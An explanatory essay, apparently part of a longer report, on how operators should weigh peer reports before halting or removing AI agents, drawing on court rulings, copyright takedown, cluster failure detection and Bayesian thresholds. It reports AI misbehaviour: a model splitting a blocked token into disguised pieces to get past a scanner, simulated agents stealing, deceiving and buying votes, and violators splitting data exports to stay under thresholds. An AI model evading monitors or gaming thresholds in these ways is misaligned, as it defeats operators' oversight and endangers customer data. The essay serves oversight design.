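The U.S. Supreme Court case *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned the 15-day suspension of John Barchi, a harness racing trainer in New York. A horse he trained came second in a race, and a test found a drug in its system. State rules presumed that the trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it, unless he could show otherwise. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. His suspension began 16 days after he learned of the drug test result.

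The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend the trainer before a hearing because it had probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe he was at fault. A testing official's word was enough at that stage, although nobody had yet challenged it. But the law set no date for the hearing and gave the racing board another 30 days after it to decide, so a trainer could easily serve the full 15-day suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court therefore required a hearing that would start and finish "without appreciable delay". Four justices wrote separately that a full hearing had to come before the suspension or immediately after it began, while the trainer could still avoid the harm.

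A 1966 law let regulators suspend bank officers charged with serious dishonesty without a hearing, either before or afterward. After a federal court ruled in 1976 that the officers were entitled to a hearing, Congress added a right to one within 30 days of a request and a decision within another 60.

In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank officer's case. A grand jury had charged Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, with making false statements to the corporation, which insures bank deposits. The corporation suspended him about six weeks later. The Court accepted the wait because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause, so a mistaken suspension was unlikely. It also noted that haste could hurt the officer, since a regulator still in doubt might leave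 the suspension in place.

The grounds for suspension were slightly weaker in *Gilbert v. Homar*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1997. State police arrested Richard Homar, a university police officer, in a drug raid on 26 August 1992 and charged him with a felony. The university suspended him without pay the same day. The criminal case ended on 1 September, but university officials did not hear his side until 18 September, and they didn't tell him then that the police had reported a confession, so he couldn't dispute it. They demoted him to groundskeeper, though he eventually received a police officer's pay for the suspension period.

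The Court held that the arrest and the charge justified suspending Homar before a hearing. It left a lower court to decide whether the later hearing had come soon enough, but noted that the risk of a mistake rose substantially once the charges were dropped.

| Case | Grounds for acting first | When a hearing had to follow |
|---|---|---|
| *Mathews v. Eldridge* | Medical reports, after a chance to reply in writing | After the payments stopped |
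| *Barry v. Barchi* | A drug test and a presumption that the trainer was at fault | Promptly, with a decision "without appreciable delay" |
| *FDIC v. Mallen* | A grand jury's charge | Within 30 days of a request, with a decision within another 60 |
| *Gilbert v. Homar* | An arrest and a felony charge | Promptly, but the Court did not decide whether 23 days was too long |

### What the court cases suggest for AI agents

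These rulings protect people against the government. They give an AI agent no right to a hearing, and an agent has no livelihood or family income to lose. A company's reason to review a halt quickly is to limit the harm from stopping an innocent agent. The rulings also set legal minimums, and they don't measure how many suspended people turned out to be innocent.

Each government body acted on more than an accusation. A peer report alone is weaker grounds than a laboratory test or a grand jury's charge. In the billing example, the test-repair agent has seen a script and drawn a conclusion from it. Before halting the accused agent, the system could check that the script exists, that the accused agent started it, and that records are arriving in the folder. Software can do this in seconds. These checks would not reveal the engineer's approval, but they would expose a report that a rival had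 invented.

*Mallen* also suggests that a halt can reasonably last longer when there are better grounds for it. The U.S. Supreme Court judged the delay by the harm to the suspended person, the government's reasons for needing the time and the likelihood of a mistake. An operator could apply the same idea by first reviewing halts based on a single unconfirmed report, unless a case that is still doing harm needs the reviewer sooner.

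Barchi's suspension could have ended before his hearing did, and an agent's review can likewise finish too late to help it. A one-hour review only slightly delays a 20-hour job, but an agent that had to finish within half an hour will miss its deadline before the reviewer clears it. The operator should set the review deadline according to the accused agent's task, because a fixed limit that suits most agents may be too long for some.

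Homar's case shows why an operator has to reconsider a halt when the evidence changes. If the reporter withdraws its report, or a reviewer finds that the reporter misread a similar script, the system should reopen the halted agent's case immediately. Otherwise the agent may stay halted for reasons that no longer apply.

An operator can also replace a suspended agent more easily than a university can replace a police officer, by starting another copy and giving it the halted agent's files. If the copy does 80% of the work during the review, the cost of an idle agent falls from $200 to $40 an hour, and the threshold for halting first under steady harm falls from 9.1% to 2.0%. But a copy may repeat whatever the original did, so the company should not let it export customer data until the review is over.

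### Copyright takedown on notice

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998, protects online services from having to pay damages when their users infringe copyright. One condition is that a service hosting the material removes it promptly after a valid complaint. The procedure for hosted material works as follows:

1. A copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends a notice that identifies the work and the material. The sender declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
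2. The service removes the material and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The user also has to accept the authority of a US federal court.
4. The service forwards the counter-notice to the sender. It restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the sender has gone to court to stop the user.

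Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim, either of infringement or that a removal was a mistake, is liable for the damage it causes. The word "knowingly" protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also makes it hard to punish people who make false claims carelessly.

Unless the dispute reaches a court, nobody has to decide whether the notice was true. Takedown is therefore harsher than the halt-first rule, under which a reviewer judges every report. Services also have an incentive to remove material when in doubt, because they may have to pay damages if they ignore a valid notice and usually lose little by removing a lawful video.

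### How often notices were questionable

For part of *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a sample of requests to remove links from Google's search results. Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, a summary of an earlier article, describes the sample as about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received in six months of 2013.

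In 4.2% of the requests, the material clearly did not match the work the sender wanted to protect. If that rate held for all 108 million requests, about 4.5 million would have this problem. A larger share, 28.4%, had features that raised questions about their validity. A questionable request may still be correct, so 28.4% is not an error rate. The 4.2% also leaves out some mistakes, because a sender can identify the right material and still be wrong about the law.

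Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* reports that automated notices mostly had problems identifying the works, while notices from smaller copyright owners mostly had problems with the underlying claim. An AI agent could make either kind of mistake, by blaming the wrong copy of a model or by identifying the right copy but misunderstanding the rule. A report form should therefore have separate fields for which agent acted and which rule its action broke, so that the reviewer can check each answer.

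Online services told Urban and colleagues that they rarely received counter-notices. Users have reasons not to send one, since it can lead to a lawsuit, and restoring a video two weeks later is little help if people wanted to watch it that day. The search requests had a further problem, since a search engine often has no account for a website's operator and may not know whom to tell about a removal.

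When few users file counter-notices, a takedown system can look more accurate than it is. Suppose 42 of every 1,000 notices target the wrong material, and one in 21 of the affected users files a counter-notice. The service would learn of only two of its 42 mistakes. An operator that treats unchallenged halts as correct would also undercount its mistakes, especially as a halted agent can't complain unless the system lets it. The operator should review every halt, or at least a random sample of those that nobody contests.

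Later research has not contradicted these findings. In a 2017 update, Urban and colleagues call the shares of questionable notices in two of their studies surprisingly high and report mistakes by both software and people. A more recent study by Goodyear covers platforms' policies on trademark complaints, including counter-notice procedures, but it relies on public documents, which can't show how often users reply or how often they succeed.

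The penalties for false claims are also uneven. A user disputing a removal must swear under penalty of perjury to believing it was a mistake, but the sender of a notice swears only to having authority to act for the copyright owner. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017a)* reports that the researchers suggested requiring notices under penalty of perjury too. An operator can't threaten an agent with perjury, but it can avoid demanding more of the accused than of the reporter. If an accused agent has to supply a ticket number to clear itself, the reporter should have to supply the file and when it saw the violation.

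An operator can check a report more easily than an online service can. A service usually can't tell from a video whether the person who posted it had permission. The company in the billing example controls the logs, the folder and the approval tickets, so it can check most reports itself. It also doesn't face damages just for letting an agent keep working after a peer complains, unless the complaint concerns harm to someone else. The poor record of takedown is therefore stronger evidence against halting agents without a review than against halting them and reviewing promptly.

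### How computer clusters drop failed machines

A computer cluster is a group of machines that share work. When one machine crashes, the others have to stop sending it work, but a slow machine can look like a crashed one. Dropping a slow machine by mistake wastes a lot of work if the cluster then moves its data elsewhere. Clusters drop and readmit some machines over and over, and may repeat that work each time.

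Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, explain how a method called SWIM deals with this. The machines watch one another without a central supervisor:

1. Each machine regularly sends another a short message and waits for an answer.
2. If no answer comes, it asks several other machines to try, in case the connection between the two is at fault.
3. If it still hears nothing, it marks the silent machine as suspected and spreads the suspicion through the group.
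4. The suspected machine can refute the suspicion by announcing that it is alive.
5. If no refutation arrives before a deadline, the others declare the machine failed and drop it.

Each status message carries a number that only the machine it describes can raise. The other machines accept a denial when its number is higher than the suspicion's, so an old suspicion still circulating can't override a newer denial.

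The simplest version of SWIM drops a machine as soon as it fails the checks, much like a halt-first rule. The version with suspicion resembles a review-first rule with a very short deadline. It detects real failures later but gives healthy machines a chance to show they are working.

The chance to deny an accusation isn't always enough, because the accusing machine may be the slow one. It may fail to read an answer that arrived on time, suspect a healthy machine, and then miss the denial too. Dadgar and colleagues showed this by deliberately overloading some machines in a cluster of 100 virtual machines. When four were overloaded, healthy machines wrongly reported hundreds of times that other healthy machines had failed.

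### What Lifeguard changed

Lifeguard adds three changes to SWIM. The first makes a machine wait longer for answers when it may be slow itself. Each machine keeps a score from 0 to 8, which rises when it misses expected answers or has to refute a suspicion about itself and falls when a check succeeds. The machine waits half a second for an answer at a score of 0 and 4.5 seconds at a score of 8.

Another change gives a suspected machine more time when only one machine suspects it. The deadline becomes shorter as other machines independently report the same suspicion. If C others have done so, the deadline is

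Max − (Max − Min) × log(C + 1)/log(4)

and it never falls below Min. In a cluster of 128 machines with the settings used in the main test, Min is 10.5 seconds and Max is 63.2 seconds. The last column of the table applies those deadlines to the export script in the billing example, which copies 500 records a minute.

| Other machines that share the suspicion | Deadline | Records copied by the deadline |
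|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2 seconds | 527 |
| 1 | 36.9 seconds | 307 |
| 2 | 21.5 seconds | 179 |
| 3 or more | 10.5 seconds | 88 |

The remaining change, the Buddy System, requires any machine that contacts a suspected machine to tell it about the suspicion, so that the suspected machine can reply sooner.

Dadgar and colleagues tested the changes on 128 copies of the software. They repeatedly paused the messages of 1 to 32 copies for about an eighth of a second to 33 seconds at a time, and counted how often any copy declared that an unpaused copy had failed. The table gives the totals across all these tests.

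| Version | All false positives | False positives reported by healthy machines |
|---|---|---|
| SWIM with suspicion | 339,002 | 1,326 |
| Slow machines wait longer | 229,574 | 436 |
| Deadline depends on other suspicions | 10,174 | 89 |
| Suspected machine hears sooner | 318,935 | 591 |
| All three changes | 5,193 | 25 |

The full version of Lifeguard cut the total number of false positives by 98.5%, and the flexible deadline alone cut it by 97%. The median time to detect a paused machine was 12.44 seconds under SWIM and 12.45 seconds under Lifeguard. The delay was slightly larger for the slowest detections: 99% of first detections happened within 17.90 seconds under Lifeguard, compared with 16.96 seconds under SWIM.

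A longer initial deadline hardly slowed the typical detection, probably because several machines notice a real failure and their suspicions soon shorten the deadline. The researchers also tried a lower minimum deadline while keeping the maximum at six times the minimum. Median detection was then 46% faster than under SWIM, with 76% fewer false positives. When they cut the maximum to twice that minimum, detection was barely any faster and total false positives rose almost to SWIM's level. Keeping a longer deadline for suspicions raised by only one machine therefore prevented many false positives while slowing detection only slightly.

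The researchers work at HashiCorp, which develops the software they tested, but Apple also includes some of the Lifeguard changes in its own implementation of SWIM.

### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

A crashed machine can't reply, so a reply is good evidence that the machine works. An AI agent that broke a rule can still deny it, so a denial proves little unless the reviewer can check it. An operator that copied SWIM exactly would therefore clear every violator that denied the accusation.

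Unlike some exclusion protocols for wireless networks, SWIM also isn't designed for machines that lie about one another. Under Lifeguard's flexible deadline, four dishonest agents could back the same false report and leave the accused little time to answer. Honest agents that copied a complaint would have the same effect, so an operator should shorten the deadline only for independent reports.

The idea that an accuser may be at fault carries over better. A reporter that has lost access to the ticket system, or whose tools have just failed several times, is more likely to misunderstand what it sees. The system could record such problems automatically and seek another opinion before halting the accused agent on that reporter's word. Unlike a reputation based on old reports, this check depends on the reporter's current condition and ends when the problem does.

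Lifeguard makes a struggling machine wait longer but still lets it raise suspicions. An operator should preserve that feature, because if a reporter's own problems disqualified its reports, a violator could get those reports dismissed by breaking the reporter's tools.

### When to ask the accused agent for an answer

A quick check for an approval can prevent many wrongful halts, but the operator must decide whether to run it before or after stopping the agent. Suppose a two-minute check clears half of innocent agents and never clears a violator. The operator receives 100 reports, of which ten are true. If the check doesn't clear an agent, the operator halts it until a full review ends. The check spares 45 innocent agents from that longer halt whether it runs before or after the initial stop.

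Checking before halting gives ten violators two more minutes, while halting first takes two more minutes of work from 90 innocent agents and forces a restart on the 45 that the check clears, which would otherwise have kept working. The table uses the earlier prices of $200 an hour for an idle agent and $500 for a restart. Steady harm is $2,000 an hour. Harm at the end is $100,000 per violator that finishes, and violators finish at a rate of 0.5 an hour.

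| Order | Assumption | Extra cost for 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then halt | Steady harm | $667 |
| Check, then halt | Harm at the end | About $16,500 |
| Halt, then check | Restarting costs $500 | $23,100 |
| Halt, then check | Restarting is free | $600 |

When restarts cause large losses, checking before the halt gives a smaller total loss in both cases. When restarts cause no loss, halting before the check gives a smaller total loss in both, although the difference is tiny when harm is steady. An operator whose agents can pause and resume cleanly can therefore halt an agent quickly and still allow a right of reply. It can stop the accused agent, check for an approval and let the agent continue two minutes later, whereas a university can't suspend a police officer that briefly.

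Very large harm also favours halting before the check. If each restart costs $500, halting first becomes cheaper than reviewing first once a violation that does its harm at the end would cost more than about $140,000.

If the company stores approvals in one place, software can check there for one that covers the export without involving the accused agent, which avoids warning a possible violator. When only the agent knows where the approval is, the system has to ask it. If the agent is still working, the operator should preserve the logs and block further exports before asking.

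The operator also has to decide how much of the accusation to reveal. Homar couldn't answer a confession that nobody had mentioned to him, and a halted agent can't explain a script without knowing which one the reviewer means. The reviewer can show the agent the script and the folder, but should check its answer before giving its tools back, because the agents in Mao and colleagues' experiment often damaged correct work after a false accusation.

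Each halt needs a deadline for someone to act, even if the agent never complains. Under the takedown law, the service must restore the material by a deadline unless whoever sent the takedown notice goes to court, but only if the user first sends a counter-notice. An operator could set the deadline automatically when it halts an agent. But if the operator released the agent whenever the deadline passed, an agent that had broken the rules could flood the reviewer with false reports and wait. It would be safer to page a second reviewer after a missed deadline and let the agent resume only work that doesn't touch customer data.

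## How much evidence should each response require?

One peer report can justify a short halt when a lot is at stake, but permanently removing an agent requires much stronger evidence. The operator has to estimate from the reports how likely it is that the accused agent broke the rule, and can then compare that probability with a separate threshold for each response. Several reports may add little evidence beyond the first if they come from copies of the same model or from agents that have read each other's complaints.

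### From a report to a probability

Suppose 1% of agents are violators, and a peer that looks at another agent's work reports 80% of violators and 5% of innocent agents. Out of 10,000 agents, peers report 80 of the 100 violators and 495 of the 9,900 innocent agents. Only 80 of the 575 reports are true, so an agent with one report against it has a 13.9% chance of being a violator.

Odds make it easier to combine several reports. Before any report, the odds that an agent is a violator are 1 to 99. A report is 16 times as likely if the agent is a violator (80%) as if it is not (5%), and statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by 16 gives 16 to 99, or a probability of 13.9%, as before. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 16 again, giving 256 to 99, or 72%.

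If a peer looked at the same work and reported nothing, that is also evidence. The peer files no report on 20% of violators and 95% of innocent agents, so the absence of a report has a likelihood ratio of 0.21.

| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| One report | 16 | 13.9% |
| One report and one silent peer | 3.4 | 3.3% |
| Two independent reports | 256 | 72% |
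| Three independent reports | 4,096 | 97.6% |

An operator that ignores silent peers will overestimate the danger. If 20 peers look at an innocent agent's work and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64%. The operator can check the logs to see how many agents opened the export script without complaining. Their silence is weaker evidence of innocence if the models rarely report anything. In Ozer and colleagues' study, agents mentioned a teammate's cheating only about 30% of the time, and at that rate the likelihood ratio of silence would be 0.74.

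In the example where the accused agent packs the customer table into a single file, the threshold for a halt was 1.4% with a two-hour review and 17% with a 100-hour review. The probability after one report is 13.9%, which justifies a halt if the review takes two hours but not if it takes 100. At the same prices, one report no longer justifies a halt when the review takes longer than about 78 hours.

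### Estimating how common violations and false alarms are

The result depends heavily on the starting share of violators. If that share is 0.1% instead of 1%, one report raises the probability to only 1.6%. If the share is 10%, one report raises the probability to 64%.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergence World* why this share is hard to determine. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each starting with ten AI agents and rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Four towns used one model each, and the fifth mixed all four. In the mixed town, eight of the ten agents broke an explicit rule at least once, but two agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 216 of the 237 violations. The share of violators was 80% or 20%, depending on whether occasional offenders count. An operator should count only violations of the kind the report alleges.

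Testing a model on its own may also give the wrong estimate of how often it commits violations. Violations made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in the Grok-only town and 0.4% in the mixed town. The researchers report one run per town, so part of that gap may be chance.

The researchers also measured how often accusations of deception were right. A language model searched the logs for deception, and they compared its flags with records of payments, votes and actions. Of 28 flags in the mixed town, 12 were right, seven were wrong, and the records weren't enough to settle the other nine, so between 43% and 75% were right. Four of the eight flags in the Grok town were wrong. None of the 29 in the Claude town was wrong, although 11 of those concerned experiments that the agents had declared. An operator can't assume that a detector will be as accurate on one team of agents as it was on another.

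Some of the wrong flags accused an agent of inventing a theft or fire that had really happened. Acting on those flags would have halted agents that had reported honestly.

### When a second report adds little

Two copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating. In the backup story, a second copy of the test-repair agent would see the same script, lack access to the same ticket and draw the same wrong conclusion. If the second copy always makes the same reports as the first, its report adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 13.9% instead of rising to 72%.

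Most pairs of agents probably fall somewhere in between. In the next table, the second agent is assumed to repeat the first one's verdict in some cases and judge independently in the rest.

| How often the second agent repeats the first | Probability after two reports |
|---|---|
| Never | 72% |
| 10% of cases | 48% |
| 20% of cases | 36% |
| 50% of cases | 22% |
| Always | 13.9% |

Even a little repetition between peers can nearly triple the rate at which both report an innocent agent. Two independent peers would both report only one innocent agent in 400, but if the second repeats the first in 10% of cases, they would both report about one in 140.

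More reports from copies of the model may never settle whether an agent committed a violation. If 1% of innocent agents do work that looks like a violation to every copy, those agents are about as common as the violators. Even 100 reports from copies could then raise the probability of a violation to only about 50%.

A company can test whether two reporting agents make the same mistakes by showing both of them the work of 1,000 innocent agents. If their mistakes are independent, both should report the same agent only two or three times. If both report the same agent 26 times, the second repeats the first one's mistakes in about half of cases. A reporter running on a different model may make different mistakes, but it still can't read a ticket without access. A software search for the approval would add more evidence than another agent's opinion about the script.

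### Deciding when there is enough evidence

An operator who always waits for a fixed number of reports wastes time when the first few are already convincing. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that lets an inspector stop sampling as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Manufacturers used it to check product quality.

The operator first chooses two error rates. Let α be the share of innocent agents that it is willing to act against, and β the share of violators that it is willing to dismiss. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the evidence so far, and continues collecting evidence until the product reaches one of two limits:

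Act at (1 − β)/α or above. Dismiss at β/(1 − α) or below.

With α = 5% and β = 10%, the operator acts when the product reaches 18 and dismisses the case when it falls to 0.105. One report brings the product to 16, so the operator needs a little more evidence. A second independent report raises it to 256, and the operator acts. If the second peer instead looks and reports nothing, the product falls to 3.4 and the case stays open. After four peers have looked and reported nothing, it is 0.03, and the operator dismisses the case.

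The two-minute approval check described earlier can supply the extra evidence instead of another report. It clears half of innocent agents and no violators, so a finding of no approval is twice as likely for a violator as for an innocent agent, and it raises the product from 16 to 32. A copied report would leave the product at 16.

If 1% of agents are violators, an accused agent whose likelihood ratio reaches 18 has only about a 15% probability of being guilty. The test limits wrongful action to roughly 5% of innocent agents, but there are 99 innocent agents for every violator. The operator can choose a limit for each response by dividing the odds at that response's threshold by the starting odds. In the customer-file example, a two-hour halt needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, while a 100-hour halt needs 20. Being 95% sure of guilt before a removal would require a ratio of about 1,900.

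Evidence can also build up across one agent's actions. OpenAI describes a model trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a secret code that grants access. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself.

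If a violator were three times as likely as an innocent agent to take each of three suspicious steps, the combined likelihood ratio would be 27. But that holds only if the steps are independent, and an innocent agent that has misread its instructions may take all three for the same harmless reason.

### Holding a report until another arrives

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to collect a second accusation without revealing the first. In an allegation escrow, someone who has experienced sexual harassment gives a complaint to a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only after a set number of other people have accused the same person. Victims often don't want to be first, because a lone accuser is easier to discredit or punish.

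People who file a complaint with the escrow don't know whether it already holds another, so unless the accusers collude, a later complaint can't be a copy of an earlier one. An operator could keep agents' reports secret in the same way, but copies of one model could still make the same mistake.

The drawback is that many complaints are never matched. Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who each harassed one to four students, using probabilities based on informal estimates from professors and students. The escrow raised the average chance of an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%, but 74% of the complaints placed in it stayed there. Requiring three complaints instead of two raised that figure to 97%.

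The escrow helped because few victims in this simulation would have complained directly. When the researchers raised the share of victims who would complain directly from 10% to 70%, the escrow slightly lowered the chance of an investigation, from 94.6% to 93.8%. A company whose agents already report 80% of violators would therefore probably gain little from an escrow.

A fast violator can also finish before a second report arrives. The export script will take another hour and 50 minutes to copy the rest of the customer table. If agents that would report the script come across it at random, once every two hours on average, there is a 40% chance that the script will finish copying the table while the first report is still in escrow.

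Ayres and Unkovic would let victims bypass the escrow and complain directly. An operator can do the same for agents, and can send a report straight to a reviewer when the accused agent has access to sensitive data. An escrow is better suited to slow, repeated misconduct that is hard to judge from one case, such as an agent that sometimes claims credit for others' work.

Someone might file a false report just to find out whether others have filed reports. To prevent this, the system should confirm that it received the report but tell the reporter nothing about other reports.

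Ayres and Unkovic also suggest that people who fear an accusation could deposit their own account soon after the events. An AI agent could deposit its account before it starts a risky task. If the accused agent in the backup story had recorded the approval ticket with the operator before copying the table, software could have rejected the report within seconds.

### A scale of responses

So far the operator could only halt the agent or do nothing, but a milder response can often prevent most of the harm. The next table assumes a two-hour review and a violator that would do $63,212 of harm on average during that time, as in the customer-file example. The other costs and effects are invented.

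| Response during the review | Cost if the agent is innocent | Share of harm prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the report and save the evidence | About $0 | 0% | Any report |
| Watch the agent closely | $20 | 50% | 0.06% |
| Withdraw risky permissions | $100 | 90% | 0.3% |
| Halt for two hours | $900 | 100% | 11.2% |

Each threshold compares a response with the milder one in the row above. Halting an innocent agent costs $800 more than withdrawing its permissions. Halting a violator prevents the last 10% of the harm, or $6,321. The threshold for halting is therefore 800/(800 + 6,321), or 11.2%, compared with 1.4% when the only alternative is doing nothing.

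One report still justifies a halt when the probability is 13.9%. If another peer has looked at the script and not complained, the probability is 3.3%, and the operator should withdraw the risky permissions without halting the agent.

The threshold for withdrawing permissions is lower than the 1% starting probability. With these prices, the company should give agents permission to export customer data for only one approved task at a time, even if nobody has reported them.

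Software has to enforce the restriction. In Emergence World, the software lets an agent use some tools only in certain places or under certain conditions, regardless of what the agent writes. Akkil and colleagues contrast this with an instruction in a prompt, which an agent may stop following over a long run.

Removal needs a different comparison, because a halted agent can't do further harm while the reviewer investigates. Suppose a wrongful removal costs $25,000 and another day of investigation would settle the case. The extra day costs $1,000 in reviewer time, plus $4,800 in lost work if the agent is innocent. Removing the agent now is cheaper when

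(1 − p) × 25,000 < 1,000 + (1 − p) × 4,800

which gives a threshold of about 95%.

The reviewer from the earlier example judges 90% of true reports and 90% of false reports correctly, so a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 9. One report plus a confirmation raises the probability that the accusation is true to only 59%. Two independent reports plus a confirmation raise it to 96%, which is enough to justify removal given the harms assumed here.

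### Who may order each response, and for how long

Software can order the mild responses immediately, but the harsher ones should need more authority and give the accused agent more chance to answer. A company could use rules like these:

| Response | Who may order it | When it ends | What the accused agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Software, after any report | After a set storage period | Keep working, without being told |
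| Watch closely | Software | After a day without new evidence | Keep working |
| Withdraw permissions | Software, after checking basic facts in the logs | When the reviewer decides | Ask a human to approve a single action |
| Halt | Software for two hours, then only a human | At the time limit, unless a human renews it | Point to records that would clear it |
| Remove | A human who was not involved in the halt | Permanent | See the evidence and answer it first |

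Whether to renew a halt at its time limit should depend on how much longer the review will take, because nobody can recover the hours already lost. If the probability is 13.9% and the only alternative is to release the agent with all its permissions, renewing the halt is worthwhile as long as the reviewer needs less than about 81 more hours. If withdrawing permissions instead would prevent 90% of the harm, that limit falls to about eight hours.

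If nobody decides in time and the agent resumes restricted work, the same evidence should not trigger a second automatic halt.

Not every operator can order all of these responses. A company that runs every agent in a system can stop any of them. On a platform that several organisations share, each controls only its own agents and depends on agreed rules for the rest. On the open internet, no central authority can stop an agent on everyone's behalf. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out which situation they are in before choosing controls. If the accused agent belongs to a business partner, for example, the company may be able to withdraw the agent's access to the customer table but may have to ask the partner to halt it.

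OpenAI used several of these steps in 2026 with a model that could work alone for long periods. It first paused internal access after the model got around its restrictions. It restored limited access with the new monitor several weeks before describing the case on 20 July. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The first version was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since adjusted it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions, but does not report a false alarm rate.

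Letting the user end the pause keeps interruptions from false alarms short. However, the user wants the work finished and may be too quick to let the agent resume. That risk may be acceptable for a minor warning, but if the agent may be stealing customer data, someone else should decide whether it resumes.

### When agents vote to remove one another

In Emergence World, a simulation run by the company Emergence AI, agents could vote to remove each other. Any agent in the town hall could make a proposal, which passed if 70% of the votes were in favour, and a removal was irreversible. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's account of the simulation, describes a vote on removing an agent called Mira after relationships and government in its town had broken down. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

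An agent called Mira voted for its own removal, but the vote is weak evidence that it deserved removal, since agents often accept blame for things they did not do. An agent called Mira committed 102 violations in the mixed town, but Emergence AI does not identify the town where the vote took place, so this may not be the same agent.

A 70% vote doesn't mean a 70% probability of a violation. In the Claude town, 98% of the 332 votes agents cast on 58 proposals of all kinds were in favour. A 70% threshold would block very little there, but it could block a lot in towns where agents disagreed more. Copies of one model that always agree may provide little more evidence than a single vote.

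Votes can also be for sale. Akkil and colleagues found about 25 explicit offers to buy votes in the Grok town but could confirm only two such deals across all five towns. An operator can let a vote trigger a review but should not let agents order a removal.

### Gaming the thresholds

An accused agent that knows the thresholds can try to stay below them, for example by copying a few hundred records a day instead of the whole table, or by dividing the work among several helpers. Dishonest reporters who know the thresholds could together file exactly as many reports as a halt requires.

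The operator can make this harder by combining evidence across days and related agents and keeping the exact thresholds secret. It can also review some dismissed reports at random. If it reviews 10%, a violator whose thefts lead to ten dismissed reports has a 65% chance of at least one review.

Each of these measures has a weakness. An innocent agent that works for months will collect some false reports, so the operator must also count the peers that saw nothing wrong. Agents may discover a secret threshold by filing reports and watching what happens. A group that controls several different models can make its reports look independent. Logs that no agent can change are therefore better evidence than any number of reports.

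### When the probabilities are wrong

The 80% and 5% rates and the 1% share of violators are all estimates. But the operator doesn't need an exact probability if every reasonable estimate leads to the same decision.

| Estimate | Share of violators | Violators reported | Innocent agents reported | Probability after one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3% | 60% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Middle | 1% | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
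| High | 3% | 90% | 2% | 58% |

If the only choice is between a two-hour halt and doing nothing, the threshold is 1.4% and halting is the better choice under all three estimates. If the operator can withdraw permissions instead, the threshold is 11.2% and halting is no longer the better choice under the low estimate. Better data is therefore worth collecting only in the second case.

The operator can also check its probability estimates against what reviewers find. Of 100 reports with an estimated 13.9% probability of being true, a reviewer should find about 14 true, though anything from 7 to 21 could be chance. If 40 turn out to be true, the operator has been underestimating the danger. The reviewer has to include reports that the system dismissed, or the operator will miss some of the mistakes.

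Another approach is to choose the threshold that works best in practice. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) did this in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, using pairs of agents that had to share clues to identify one character in a group. A simple program estimated the chance of success from signs that the model was unsure what to write next. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the system restarted the game. The researchers chose the program and its threshold using one set of games and tested them on another.

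| Method, with Qwen2.5-72B | Games won |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.8% |
| Best program, one restart allowed | 70.1% |
| Best program, two restarts allowed | 72.2% |
| Worst program | 62.0% |
| Resetting only the agent that caused the alarm | 56.6% |

The quality of the estimates mattered, since the worst program barely helped, but they didn't have to be perfect. The researchers read 50 cases in which the alarm went off with another model and found no clear fault in 24% of them. A false alarm in a game only adds turns, though the games took 1.6 times as many turns with one restart allowed and 1.9 times as many with two. Halting the billing agent, however, may leave customers with double charges.

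Resetting one agent did not help, perhaps because the other agent and the earlier messages could still mislead it. An operator may therefore have to correct a shared file or chat as well as halt the agent that put false information in it.

Barbi and colleagues could restart a game because nothing in it was permanent. But in a fishing game where agents had already used up shared fish, their system could only repeat the latest discussion. They also had hundreds of games with known results to learn from. A company may have only a few confirmed violations, so it would have to add its own test cases.

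### Very large harms and very weak evidence

With $10 million at stake and a two-hour review, the probability of harm needed to justify a halt was about one in 7,000. If 1% of agents were about to do that much harm, the company should halt every agent before anyone filed a report.

A company that reaches this conclusion has given its agents too much access. A business can't run with every agent halted, so the company can instead require a human to approve the few actions that could do $10 million of harm. If this prevents 90% of the harm, the threshold for halting an agent is still only 0.13%. If it prevents 99.9%, the threshold returns to 11.2%, and the company can again wait for real evidence before halting an agent.

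The starting probability also has to match the accusation. Perhaps 1% of agents break some data rule, but far fewer would try to destroy the company. If only one in a million would, a report with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises the probability to about one in 62,500, which is below even the one-in-7,000 threshold. A reporter therefore can't get an agent halted just by alleging something worse.

Nobody can measure a rate of one in a million with a few thousand test runs, so the operator can't rely on that figure for its most dangerous systems. It has to block the most harmful actions in advance. Emergence AI gives another reason to do so, arguing that groups of agents can break down too suddenly for anyone to monitor them and intervene in time. Earlier warning may still be possible, because the towns in its simulations were already behaving very differently within the first week.
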